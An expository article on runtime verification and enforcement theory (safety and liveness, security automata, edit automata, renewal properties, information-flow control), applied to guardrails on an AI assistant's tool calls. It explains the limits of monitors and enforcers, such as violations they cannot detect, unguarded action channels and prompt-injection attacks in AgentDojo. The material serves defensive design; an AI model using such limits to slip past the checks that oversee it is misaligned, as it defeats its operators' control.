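# Enforceability versus monitorability: which requirements a runtime mechanism can prevent from being violated, and which it can only watch

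## What a monitor and an enforcer each do

A runtime monitor observes the steps a system takes as it runs and reports whether the system has broken a requirement. A runtime enforcer intercepts those steps and controls which ones take effect, so that the system does not break the requirement. Neither needs a proof about the system's code beforehand.

The question of what such mechanisms can achieve comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. The question has since come up again for AI agents, which are language models that act through tool calls such as sending an email or moving money. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies a guardrail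 in front of those calls can enforce, and how much work it would block in doing so.

Monitors and enforcers do not handle the same set of requirements. An enforcer can guarantee some requirements even though no monitor could ever give a final verdict on them. There are also requirements that a monitor can check but no enforcer can guarantee, for instance because the violation happens where the enforcer has no power to stop it.

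### An assistant and four requirements

Suppose a small firm has an assistant that can read files, send messages and make payments, and that receives confirmations when payments arrive. Each of these steps is an *action*. We write the actions as `read`, `send`, `pay` and `confirm`, and attach data where it matters, as in `pay(300)`. A *run* (or trace) is the whole sequence of actions, finite or infinite, and a *prefix* is the part of a run up to some point.

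The theory uses infinite runs because many systems have no planned end, even though someone eventually switches every real assistant off. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent a program that terminates by repeating its final state forever.

The firm has four requirements. After reading a secret file, the assistant must never send a message (the no-send rule, adapted from Schneider's example). A confirmation must eventually follow every payment (the confirmation rule). The assistant must eventually settle for good in a supervised mode, in which a person reviews its work (the settling rule). Payments on any one day must not total more than 500 euros (the cap).

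Linear temporal logic gives a compact notation for such rules. Its basic operator is *until*, written U. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) defines φ U ψ to hold if ψ holds now or at some later position and φ holds at every position before that. Two common abbreviations are F φ ("eventually φ"), which is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ"), which is short for ¬F ¬φ.

| Requirement | In notation | A run that satisfies it | A run that violates it |
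|---|---|---|---|
| No-send rule | G (readSecret → G ¬send) | send, readSecret, then only payments | readSecret, send, then anything |
| Confirmation rule | G (pay → F confirm) | pay, confirm, pay, confirm, and so on forever | pay, then only reads forever |
| Settling rule | F G supervised | ten actions in normal mode, then supervised mode forever | switching between the modes forever |
| Cap | G (spentToday ≤ 500) | pay(300), pay(200), then only reads | pay(300), pay(250) on the same day, then anything |

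Small choices in the notation change the requirement. The formula for the confirmation rule lets one confirmation cover every earlier payment. If the firm wants a separate confirmation for each payment, the actions need identifiers and the formula must match them up. The cap needs a running total, which plain temporal logic does not have. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keep counters alongside the trace and evaluate each comparison at each action. Each result is then true or false, and the temporal part of the formula works as before. Ray's version of a cap also requires a trusted clock to supply the date, since an assistant that could set the date could reset its own limit.

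All four requirements are *properties*, meaning that whether a run satisfies them depends on that run alone. Some reasonable requirements are not properties, such as a requirement that the assistant's messages reveal nothing about the secret file. Whether a message reveals something depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had said something else, and no single run contains that information. Schneider uses information flow as his example of a policy that is not a property, and he concludes that a mechanism that watches only one execution cannot enforce exactly that policy. Mechanisms said to enforce it actually enforce something stricter. The no-send rule is stricter in this way because it also forbids many harmless messages.

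### Bad prefixes, safety and liveness

A *bad prefix* of a property is a prefix that no continuation can turn into a run that satisfies the property. For the no-send rule, "readSecret, send" is a bad prefix, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo the send. "readSecret" alone is not a bad prefix, because the assistant can still avoid sending anything.

A property is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad thing. Alpern and Schneider note that, under the definition, this bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point. The no-send rule and the cap are both safety properties. In the run that violates the cap, the bad thing happens at the second payment, which takes the day's total to 550.

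A *liveness property* is a property that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. The confirmation rule is a liveness property because even after "pay, pay, pay", a single confirm would satisfy it. A run with one payment followed by reads forever violates the rule but has no bad prefix, because at every point the next action might still be a confirmation. The settling rule is also a liveness property, because however often the assistant has switched modes, it can switch once more and stay. The two rules still differ in what an enforcer can do about them, and distinguishing them requires the finer classes of response and persistence properties.

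Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the assistant must send nothing until a confirmation arrives, and a confirmation must eventually arrive (¬send U confirm). This requirement splits into a safety property, "no message before the first confirmation", which is violated as soon as an early message is sent, and a liveness property, "a confirmation eventually arrives", which has no definite point of violation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way.

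Their proof uses topology, but the construction can be explained without it. For any property P, let S be the set of runs whose every prefix has a continuation in P. S is a safety property because any run outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and no run with that prefix is in S. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside S. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. A prefix either has a continuation in P, which is also in L, or has none, in which case all its continuations are outside S and so in L. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P.

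The split is useful to someone designing an enforcer, because a mechanism that can only block actions may be able to enforce S even when it cannot enforce P as a whole. The designer needs this particular split, because Alpern and Schneider also show that, for any system with more than one state, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, and that decomposition has no part that a blocking mechanism could enforce.

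### Verdicts out, or actions out

In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011), a monitor turns a sequence of actions into a sequence of verdicts, while an enforcer turns a sequence of actions into another sequence of actions and may have a memory for holding some of the input actions back.

Suppose the assistant attempts "readSecret, pay(40), send". A monitor for the no-send rule outputs "undecided", "undecided", "violated". The last verdict comes at the moment of the violation, which is as early as possible, but the message has already gone out. That is enough for an audit or an alarm, but it does not keep the secret. An enforcer receives the same three actions as proposals. It allows the first two and blocks the third, either by halting the assistant, as Schneider's security automata do, or by dropping the message and letting the assistant continue.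 Either way, an outside observer sees only "readSecret, pay(40)".

A monitor and an enforcer can use the same checking logic. Xiao and colleagues compile each requirement on an AI agent into a single automaton, which they use both to block tool calls before they execute and to grade recorded sessions afterwards. They prove that the two uses agree for safety properties, provided the environment has behaved as the specification assumes. A recorded session then fails exactly when some prefix of it was already a permanent violation. The automaton is an enforcer when it is placed in front of the tool and can refuse calls.

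In practice, the distinction between monitors and enforcers is not always clear. Falcone and colleagues observe that a verification monitor may run an exception handler when it detects an error, which changes the rest of the execution. A tool that does this is no longer purely a monitor, though it still acts after the first violation.

### What a monitor can settle

A monitor's verdicts are useful only if they are final. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues postulate in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* that a verdict must rest on a finite prefix and that no later action may revoke it. A monitor may therefore output "violated" only after a bad prefix, and "satisfied" only after a *good prefix*, one whose every continuation satisfies the property. Otherwise it must remain undecided.

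On the classical definition, a property is *monitorable* if every finite prefix u has a finite continuation v such that uv is either a good prefix, which settles for good that the property is satisfied, or a bad prefix, which settles for good that it is violated. The literature usually credits this definition to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, who in 2006 defined monitorability relative to one given prefix. According to Aceto and colleagues, later authors added the requirement that it hold for *every* prefix, and Pnueli and Zaks seem to have had in mind the weaker requirement that it hold for some prefix. Under the stronger version, which is now standard, a monitor never reaches a state where no further observation could produce a verdict.

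The no-send rule passes this test because, whatever has happened so far, "readSecret, send" would violate it. The cap also passes, because pay(501) would violate it. The confirmation rule fails because no prefix is bad, since a confirmation may still come, and no prefix is good, since the assistant may always make another payment that nobody confirms. A monitor for it would output "undecided" forever. The settling rule fails in the same way.

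Some monitorable properties are not safety properties. "At least one confirmation eventually arrives" is a liveness property, and a monitor can declare it satisfied as soon as a confirmation comes in. A monitor can also miss violations of a monitorable requirement. For example, the requirement that the assistant stay under the cap *and* that at least one confirmation eventually arrive is monitorable, because an oversized payment would settle it from any prefix that has not already broken the cap. But an assistant that reads files forever and never pays anyone violates the requirement without the monitor ever detecting it. Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. Bauer proved that deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, so a quick test on the formula's syntax is very unlikely to exist, though checking for safety is just as hard.

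Much of this changes when runs have a definite end. Xiao and colleagues work with finite sessions and distinguish permanent violations from pending obligations. After a payment without a confirmation, the run does not yet satisfy the confirmation rule, but a later confirmation can still fulfill the obligation, so their system does not block. If the session closes with the payment still unconfirmed, the pending obligation becomes a failure. A monitor can therefore judge the confirmation rule for an agent whose sessions close, but only when the session ends, after the payment has already been made.

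### What the builder of an enforcer has to ask

An enforcer is *sound* if every run it lets out satisfies the property. It is *transparent* if it leaves runs that already satisfy the property unchanged, or replaces them only with runs that are equivalent under a stated relation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an enforcer that blocks everything is sound for both the no-send rule and the cap.

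By these standards, some enforcers can enforce the confirmation rule, even though it can't be monitored. Ray argues that an enforcer that can hold actions back can keep each payment until its confirmation appears and then release both. A gate can't do this because it must decide on each payment at once. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it spoils the compliant run "pay, confirm". So whether a requirement is enforceable depends on the mechanism and its surroundings as well as on the formula.

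1. Which class does the requirement fall in? If some violation has no bad prefix, a mechanism that can only block or halt cannot be both sound and transparent for it.
2. Can anyone undo the action, or hold it back for a while? Holding a payment until its confirmation appears works only if the confirmation can come first. A bank that confirms only the payments it has received will never send one.
3. Which actions can the enforcer stop? It can refuse a payment. It has no say over whether the bank confirms.
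4. What deadlines apply? Schneider notes that "nobody is denied the resource forever" is not a safety property, but becomes one with a maximum waiting time. "A confirmation follows within three days" likewise has bad prefixes, which a monitor can detect.
5. Where does the mechanism sit? At the tool-call interface it can test a call's arguments beforehand, but it learns the call's result only after the tool has run.
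6. How reliable are its checks? Adding up payments is arithmetic. Ray's assistant also has a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, and there the enforcer depends on a classifier that will sometimes be wrong.

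## Halting a program before it breaks a rule

An enforcer that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Schneider derived this limit from what such an enforcer can observe and do. It runs alongside a program, the *target*, and observes each step just before the target takes it. It then either allows the step or terminates the target. Schneider calls such mechanisms EM, for execution monitoring, although they are enforcers in the terminology above.

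EM excludes any mechanism that uses information beyond the steps the target has taken so far. Compilers and theorem provers are excluded because they analyze the program's text and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs. Tools that rewrite the program before it starts are also excluded. An EM mechanism cannot predict the target's next steps or find out what the target would have done with a different input.

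### Three conditions that add up to safety

Schneider defines a policy P broadly, as any test that a *set* of runs passes or fails. A target satisfies P if the set Π of all the runs it could produce passes. P must meet three conditions for an EM mechanism to be able to enforce it.

1. The test must work on single runs. The mechanism observes only one run, so it needs a test P̂ that applies to that run without reference to any other. The target satisfies the policy exactly when each of its runs passes: P(Π) holds if and only if P̂(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
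2. An unacceptable prefix must stay unacceptable. Suppose a prefix τ fails the test but some longer run that begins with τ passes. The mechanism cannot let τ happen in the hope of a good continuation, because the target might stop right after τ, and τ would then be the whole run. It has to prevent τ, which also prevents the acceptable longer run. To rule such cases out, Schneider requires that if P̂(τ) is false, then P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
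3. Every rejection must happen after finitely many steps. If P̂(σ) is false, then P̂ must already be false for some finite prefix of σ.

A policy that a mechanism can enforce by halting the program is a safety property, meaning that every run that violates it has a bad prefix. The mechanism rejects a violating run after finitely many steps, so some finite prefix of the run fails the test. An unacceptable prefix stays unacceptable however the run continues, so every continuation of that prefix fails too, which makes it a bad prefix.

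The confirmation rule does not meet these conditions. "Pay" breaks the rule if the run ends there, but "pay, confirm" satisfies it, so an unacceptable prefix can become acceptable. Counting every unfinished run as acceptable would avoid this problem but violate the third condition, because "pay" followed by reads forever breaks the rule even though all its finite prefixes would be acceptable.

The target may stop at any time, so finite runs count as complete runs here, which affects how a rule should be worded. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, gives the example of the set of infinite runs that begin with a given action. This set is a safety property if only infinite runs exist, but not if finite runs count too, because the empty run is outside the set and can still be extended to a run inside it. A halting enforcer therefore has trouble with the rule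 "every run begins with a login". Wording the rule as "nothing else happens before the first login" avoids the problem, since a run with no actions satisfies it.

### The security automaton

Schneider's *security automaton* specifies a safety property and can also serve as its enforcer. It consists of

- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ of initial states, chosen from Q,
- a countable set I of input symbols, which represent the target's steps, and
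- a transition function δ, which takes a state and an input symbol and returns the set of states the automaton may move to. This set can be empty.

The automaton can be in several states at once. Its current set of states, Q′, starts as Q₀. When the target is about to take a step s, the automaton replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If the new set is empty, the enforcer terminates the target before it takes the step. Otherwise, the target proceeds.

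Schneider's first example forbids a Send after a FileRead. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and stays there until a FileRead moves it to the state "file read". In "file read", Send has no transition, and every other step leaves the state unchanged. The table shows two runs, in which Compute stands for a step that neither reads nor sends.

| Run | Proposed step | Q′ before | Q′ after | Effect |
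|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Send | {no file read} | {no file read} | step happens |
| | FileRead | {no file read} | {file read} | step happens |
| | Compute | {file read} | {file read} | step happens |
| Halted | FileRead | {no file read} | {file read} | step happens |
| | Compute | {file read} | {file read} | step happens |
| | Send | {file read} | empty | enforcer terminates the target |
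| | Compute | – | – | never happens |

The accepted run contains a Send, but it comes before the file read.

This automaton only has to remember whether a read has occurred. Other policies need more state, which Schneider keeps in variables. His automaton for access control stores a set of triples, each recording that a user holds a particular right to an object, and updates the set as users grant and remove rights. An automaton for the firm's cap would store the date and the day's total.

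Consulting the automaton at every machine instruction would add a lot of overhead. Schneider points out that the enforcer can skip any step that would leave the state unchanged. In the example, it needs to intercept only FileRead until the first read, and only Send after that. The filter that picks out these steps needs protection too, since a target that corrupts it can get around the rule.

The automaton can also prevent only the actions that its input symbols cover. A program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the automaton cannot stop any that its author left out of the definition of Send.

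### When the limit is exact

Schneider's theorem shows that no EM mechanism can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no EM mechanism either. The enforcer needs enough control over the target to stop it from taking further steps, and no enforcer can stop some things, such as the passage of time. Every relevant step must also reach the automaton, and the target must not be able to overwrite the automaton's state. Basin and colleagues later found necessary and sufficient conditions for enforceability by separating the actions an enforcer can stop from those it can only observe.

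Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, determine exactly which properties a halting enforcer can enforce, assuming that every action passes through the enforcer and that it can stop any action. They model the enforcer as a *truncation automaton*, whose transition function takes the current state and the proposed action and returns either a new state or an instruction to halt. They prove that a truncation automaton can enforce a property while leaving compliant runs unchanged if and only if the property is a computable safety property that the empty run satisfies.

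A construction shows that every such property has an enforcer. The enforcer is an automaton whose state is the list of all actions so far. When the target proposes an action, the automaton checks whether the list would still satisfy the property with that action added. If so, it lets the action through and extends the list. Otherwise it halts. If the whole run satisfies the property, so does every prefix, because no run with a violating prefix can satisfy the property, and the automaton never halts. If the run violates the property, some prefix fails the check, and the automaton halts before that prefix is complete. The actions it has already let through satisfy the property, because it checked the list at every step.

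To prove the other direction by contradiction, suppose a truncation automaton enforces a property that is not a safety property. Then some violating run has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes has a compliant continuation. The automaton must let each prefix through, because the target might go on to complete a compliant run, and compliant runs must come out unchanged. It therefore lets the whole violating run through, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the property. For the confirmation rule, one such run is "pay" followed by reads forever.

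The condition on the empty run excludes exactly one computable safety property, the one that forbids every run. An empty run that violates a safety property is a bad prefix, and every run begins with the empty run, so no run satisfies the property. Even an enforcer that halts the target immediately produces the empty run, which violates the property. Ligatti and colleagues conclude that no sound enforcer of any kind exists for this property, but the exclusion matters little in practice.

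The remaining safety properties include many that people care about. Ligatti and colleagues list access control and Chinese Wall policies among the policies that halting enforcers have handled successfully. A Chinese Wall policy bars someone who has seen one company's data from seeing a competitor's.

### Information flow depends on runs that did not happen

The requirement that the assistant's messages reveal nothing about the secret file is not a property, and a small example proves it. Suppose the file contains one bit, and the assistant reads it and then sends one bit to an outsider. There are four possible runs, since the file may hold 0 or 1 and the message may be 0 or 1. Now consider three assistants:

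- one that always sends 0, whatever the file contains,
- one that always sends 1, and
- one that copies the bit from the file into the message.

The two constant assistants reveal nothing, and between them they can produce all four runs. If "reveals nothing" were a property, all four runs would have to be acceptable. The copying assistant would then be acceptable too, because it produces only these runs, even though it reveals the secret completely. So a test that checks runs one at a time cannot accept both constant assistants and reject the copying one.

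In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a whole set of runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, where each inner set is the complete behavior of one permitted system. Noninterference, one of their examples, requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Whether a run is allowed then depends on whether the system could also have produced a matching run without those commands. An example outside confidentiality is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under a second. Unlike the same limit on the mean within each run, this is not a property, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

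A halting enforcer can introduce a leak. Removing runs never breaks a safety property, since the remaining runs are still acceptable, but it can break an information-flow policy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that chooses unpredictably whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that they must not depend on it. Removing every run except those in which the system chose to output the secret makes each output reveal the bit. Stopping a run may also reveal information, and Clarkson and Schneider note that one well-known definition of secrecy is designed to allow leaks through termination.

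### What a stricter rule gives up

Removing runs never breaks a safety property, so an enforcer for a stricter rule also enforces every safety property that the rule implies. A stricter rule can also protect secrets if it rules out leaks. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker call this *conservative* enforcement in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. The output always satisfies the policy, but the enforcer may also interfere with runs that already satisfied it. They give access control as an example of a simpler policy that an enforcer might use in place of information flow.

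In the one-bit example, the no-send rule halts all three assistants, although two of them are harmless. This matters more when much of the target's ordinary work involves sending something after reading something secret, as most of an office assistant's work could.

More precise rules block fewer harmless actions. Information-flow control attaches a label such as "secret" or "untrusted" to each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever the program computes from it. The enforcer then checks the labels before each sensitive action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind for AI agents. The main difficulty is that anything a language model writes after reading a labeled document may depend on that document, so all of that output gets the label. FIDES avoids some of this by storing tool results in variables.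 The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, so its own context keeps the less restrictive label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks in the benchmark. With the policy checks on, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. So part of the loss under a strict rule comes from how the agent handles data, and a better design can recover it. But the guarantee is weaker than noninterference. They describe it as a combination of safety and *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the program passes along directly but not everything an observer might infer from the program's choices.

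Better design reduces the loss but does not remove it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents in which any agent that touches sensitive data permanently keeps the sensitive label. They measured the share of tool calls that introduce the label or run under it. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls in a task of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout with direct links, and a ring layout raised it by about 3 points. Adding agents and concentrating the sensitive tools in a few of them both reduced the label's spread, but some remained even in the ideal layout. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels safely. Their simulation involved no language models and counted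 calls at risk of being blocked, so it does not show how much useful work a real deployment would lose.

### Combining halting enforcers

Suppose the firm runs one halting enforcer for the no-send rule and another for the cap. An action takes effect only if both enforcers allow it, and either can terminate the assistant. A run therefore continues without being halted exactly when it satisfies both rules, so the pair enforces the conjunction of the two policies. The conjunction is itself a safety property, because any run that violates it violates at least one of the rules, and a bad prefix for that rule is also a bad prefix for the conjunction.

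A single automaton can also enforce both policies, with a state that records whether the assistant has read a secret and how much it has spent today. Schneider recommends writing the policies separately, because several small automata are easier to understand than one large one. Separate automata also let each machine in a distributed system enforce the rules about its own steps. This reduces communication, and enforcing each rule then relies on only one machine.

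Combining two enforcers is simple when they halt the target, because once one has halted it, the other's records no longer matter. If the first enforcer instead dropped a payment and let the assistant continue, the second might already have counted that payment toward the day's total and would later block payments that were within the cap.

If the firm accepts any run that satisfies *either* of two rules, it needs a single automaton that tracks both rules and halts the assistant only when it has broken both. Two separate enforcers running side by side would halt the assistant as soon as it broke one rule, even if it was still complying with the other.

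### Everything else stops too

Termination ends the whole run, including any remaining actions that are allowed. If the assistant has read a secret file, still has twenty invoices to pay and then tries to send one message, the enforcer terminates the assistant and the invoices stay unpaid. This does not violate transparency, which protects only runs that satisfy the property from beginning to end. An enforcer can therefore be sound and transparent but still too disruptive to use, particularly if the target often attempts forbidden actions by mistake.

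Halting can also leave a transaction half finished. Schneider gives an automaton for a policy under which a service provider, once paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A provider that takes the money and then stops running complies, since it takes no forbidden step. So does one that the enforcer terminates for trying to do something else first. The customer would prefer a guarantee that service follows payment, but that is not a safety property.

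Schneider grants that termination "might seem draconian" and considers notifying the target instead, so that it can try a different step. The assistant could then give up on its message and go on paying invoices. According to Schneider, letting an enforcer notify as well as terminate doesn't change which policies it can enforce, but requiring it to always let the target continue leaves it able to enforce fewer. For example, a policy may limit how many steps can pass before a user gets a resource. A target that has used up the limit and cannot provide the resource can comply only by stopping.

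## Holding back, dropping and inserting actions

If an enforcer drops the forbidden message and lets the assistant continue, the assistant can still pay all twenty invoices. This enforces the same no-send rule as before, with much less disruption to the firm. Enforcers that change a run can also enforce requirements that no halting enforcer can, including the confirmation rule. To do that, they need either permission to delay actions or a standard for when two runs count as equivalent.

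### Suppression, insertion and edit automata

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, define three enforcers of this kind. A *suppression automaton* can drop a proposed action and let the target continue. An *insertion automaton* can output actions that the target never proposed. An *edit automaton* can do both. All three can also allow an action or halt the target.

Each automaton has a finite or countably infinite set Q of states, an initial state q₀ and a partial function δ, which takes the proposed action a and the current state q and returns the next state. A suppression automaton adds a function ω, which returns + (allow) or − (drop) wherever δ is defined. An insertion automaton instead adds a partial function γ, which returns a finite, non-empty sequence of actions τ and a new state. An edit automaton has all of these parts, (Q, q₀, δ, γ, ω). At most one of δ and γ is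 defined for any action and state, so the automaton is deterministic.

| Move | Condition | Output | Next state | Proposed action a | Which automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | δ(a, q) = q′ and ω(a, q) = + | a | q′ | used up | all three (an insertion automaton needs no ω) |
| Drop | δ(a, q) = q′ and ω(a, q) = − | nothing | q′ | used up | suppression, edit |
| Insert | γ(a, q) = (τ, q′) | τ | q′ | still waiting | insertion, edit |
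| Halt | neither δ nor γ has a value | nothing | q | discarded, with everything after it | all three |

After inserting an action, an edit automaton processes the proposed action again in its new state. It can therefore replace an action by inserting the replacement and then dropping the original.

These extra moves enlarge the set of enforceable properties only if the enforcer has some freedom in how it outputs compliant runs. Suppose it must output every compliant run in step, so that each action takes effect before it considers the next one. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, if the target can produce any finite run, all three automata then enforce exactly the safety properties, as halting enforcers do. The enforcer has to change any unacceptable prefix because the target might stop there. If the target instead continues and the run becomes compliant, the enforcer can no longer output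 that run in step.

Knowing how the target program behaves loosens this limit. Suppose a program always acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it, and a new rule permits only one use. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release through, whereas a halting enforcer would block the release as well. If the rule instead requires at least one use, an insertion automaton can add one when the program is about to release the resource unused, which a suppression automaton cannot do.

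### Runs that count as the same

An enforcer can enforce more requirements if some changes to a run don't alter the run's meaning. For example, closing a file twice may have the same effect as closing it once.

Ligatti and colleagues give an example of a policy that a suppression automaton can enforce and an insertion automaton can't. A system offers authenticated and unauthenticated logins but requires users to authenticate. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one counts as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login. If the user authenticates afterwards, the output is equivalent to what the user did, and otherwise the automaton has output nothing. An insertion automaton can't let the unauthenticated login through, because the user may never authenticate. If it inserts an authenticated login itself, the user may supply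 another one later, and two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one. If it halts, it may cut off a user who was about to authenticate.

Their example of a requirement that an insertion automaton can enforce and a suppression automaton can't is the San Francisco cable car. A passenger may board once and must show a ticket, either before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. When a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton adds the act of showing it. A suppression automaton can't add anything, and if it drops the boarding, it blocks a valid trip by a passenger who would have shown her ticket a moment later.

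Dropping therefore helps with actions that may be bad and that nobody will miss, and inserting helps with required actions that are harmless to repeat. Neither suits the confirmation rule, because the firm will miss a dropped payment and a made-up confirmation is worthless.

### Holding a payment until its confirmation arrives

An edit automaton can hold an action back by dropping it when the target proposes it, storing it in its state and inserting it later. The table shows this for the confirmation rule, with confirmations included in the sequence of actions the enforcer receives.

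| Proposed action | Buffer afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | empty | `read` |
| `pay(40)` | `pay(40)` | nothing |
| `read` | `pay(40)`, `read` | nothing |
| `confirm` | empty | `pay(40)`, `read`, `confirm` |
| `pay(60)` | `pay(60)` | nothing |
| `read` | `pay(60)`, `read` | nothing |
| `read`, and so on forever | grows by one `read` each time | nothing |

The mechanism holds the first payment until its confirmation arrives, then outputs both. The confirmation for the second payment never arrives, so the total output is "read, pay(40), read, confirm", the longest prefix of the assistant's run that satisfies the rule. A firm might have preferred some other treatment of a bad run, and soundness and transparency give very little guidance on which treatment is right. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) examines this gap.

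The automaton also holds back the reads, because here a compliant run must come out in its original order. One missing confirmation therefore blocks everything after it, and the buffer grows without limit. If the firm accepts a payment that comes out later than some unrelated reads, the automaton can let the reads through and hold only the payment. Ligatti and colleagues use this freedom to reorder actions in a market example, where a customer must pay for every apple taken and paying before taking is equivalent to taking before paying. When a customer pays first, their automaton holds the payment, lets the customer keep browsing, and outputs the taking and the payment together once the customer takes the apples. Neither a suppression automaton nor an insertion automaton can enforce this policy.

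Databases do something similar when they record the steps of a transaction in an *intentions log* and carry them out only if the transaction completes. In practice, the enforcer has to release the held actions as a single unit, because a crash after it outputs `pay(40)` and before it outputs `confirm` would leave the half-finished run it was supposed to prevent.

If every run is finite, buffering can enforce any property that the empty run satisfies and that the enforcer can check. Ligatti and colleagues prove this even under the strictest standard, which requires a compliant run to come out exactly as it went in, though possibly later. The enforcer holds back actions until the run so far satisfies the property, then releases them. A compliant run satisfies the property at its end, so all its actions are released.

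### Infinite runs and the renewal property

An infinite run has no end at which to release the buffer, so the enforcer needs opportunities to release it along the way. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues identified the properties that provide enough of them. Write P̂(σ) for "the run σ satisfies the property". P̂ is an *infinite renewal property* if, for every infinite run σ,

P̂(σ) ⇔ the set {τ : τ is a finite prefix of σ and P̂(τ)} is infinite.

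An infinite run is thus acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. Requirements of this form are called response properties in the temporal-logic literature. The confirmation rule is one of them if a finite run counts as acceptable when a confirmation has followed every payment in it. An infinite run that complies with the rule reaches such a point again and again, while a run with a payment that nobody ever confirms has no such point after that payment.

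Every safety property is also a renewal property. If a run satisfies a safety property, all its prefixes are acceptable, and if an infinite run violates the property, only finitely many of its prefixes are acceptable. Some renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, such as the requirement that the assistant obey both the cap and the confirmation rule.

The edit automaton that enforces a renewal property generalizes the payment buffer. Its state records the sequence o it has already output and the sequence b it is holding, both empty at the start. When the target proposes an action a, the automaton checks whether o followed by b and then a satisfies the property.

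- If it does, the automaton inserts b, allows a and empties the buffer.
- If it does not, the automaton drops a and adds it to the end of b.

The construction needs both directions of the equivalence in the definition. For soundness, if the automaton releases its buffer only finitely many times, the output is either empty or a finite run that passed the check. If it releases its buffer infinitely often, it outputs the whole infinite run, which has infinitely many acceptable prefixes and is therefore acceptable by the right-to-left direction. For transparency, a compliant finite run passes the check at its last action, so the automaton outputs all of it. A compliant infinite run has infinitely many acceptable prefixes by the left-to-right direction, and each of them triggers a release, so no action stays in the buffer forever.

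Ligatti and colleagues claim this result only for "reasonable" renewal properties, which meet two conditions. The empty run must satisfy the property, because the automaton outputs the empty run if nothing the target does is ever acceptable. There must also be an algorithm that decides whether any given finite run satisfies the property, because the automaton makes this check at every step.

Small changes in a requirement can take it out of this class. Suppose the firm wants a separate confirmation for each payment, and payments overlap, as in "pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3" and so on. The bank eventually confirms every payment, but from the first payment on, at least one is always outstanding. If a finite run with an outstanding payment is unacceptable, the only acceptable prefix of this run is the empty one, so the automaton holds back every action forever.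 The firm can avoid the problem by treating runs as equivalent when they differ only in the order of actions belonging to different payments. The enforcer can then release each payment together with its confirmation, and a missing confirmation holds up only its own payment.

The settling rule requires the assistant to eventually stay in supervised mode for good. This is a liveness property that no edit automaton can enforce while leaving compliant runs unchanged. Suppose one could. The assistant takes one action in normal mode and then switches to supervised mode. If it stays there forever, the run complies, so the enforcer must eventually release the normal-mode action. Once it does, the assistant takes another normal-mode action and returns to supervised mode. The enforcer must likewise eventually release that action. If this repeats forever, the assistant never settles, and the enforcer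 releases the entire violating run.

Ligatti and colleagues noticed one exception to the renewal condition. An edit automaton can sometimes enforce a property outside the class if only one compliant continuation remains. Suppose a rule allows a program only to do nothing or to send a heartbeat signal forever. The infinite run of heartbeats has just one acceptable prefix, the empty run, so this is not a renewal property, and an automaton that buffered the heartbeats would never release them. But after the first heartbeat, the automaton can produce heartbeats forever and ignore whatever the program does next. The output then always satisfies the rule, and it equals the program's run if the program complies. This requires the automaton to be able to compute the single remaining continuation. If the rule also permitted a `read` at any one point among the heartbeats, there would be many possible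 continuations, and the automaton could not determine in advance which one to produce.

### When the target notices the delay

The theory of edit automata assumes that the target keeps proposing actions while the enforcer holds earlier ones back. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, developed a different model because many programs don't work this way. In one of their examples, a program reads an input and then prints it. If the enforcer holds back the read, the program has nothing to print and waits. Similarly, if the firm's assistant needs the contents of a file to decide whom to pay, holding back the read until the payment and its confirmation appear would stop the assistant from ever proposing the payment.

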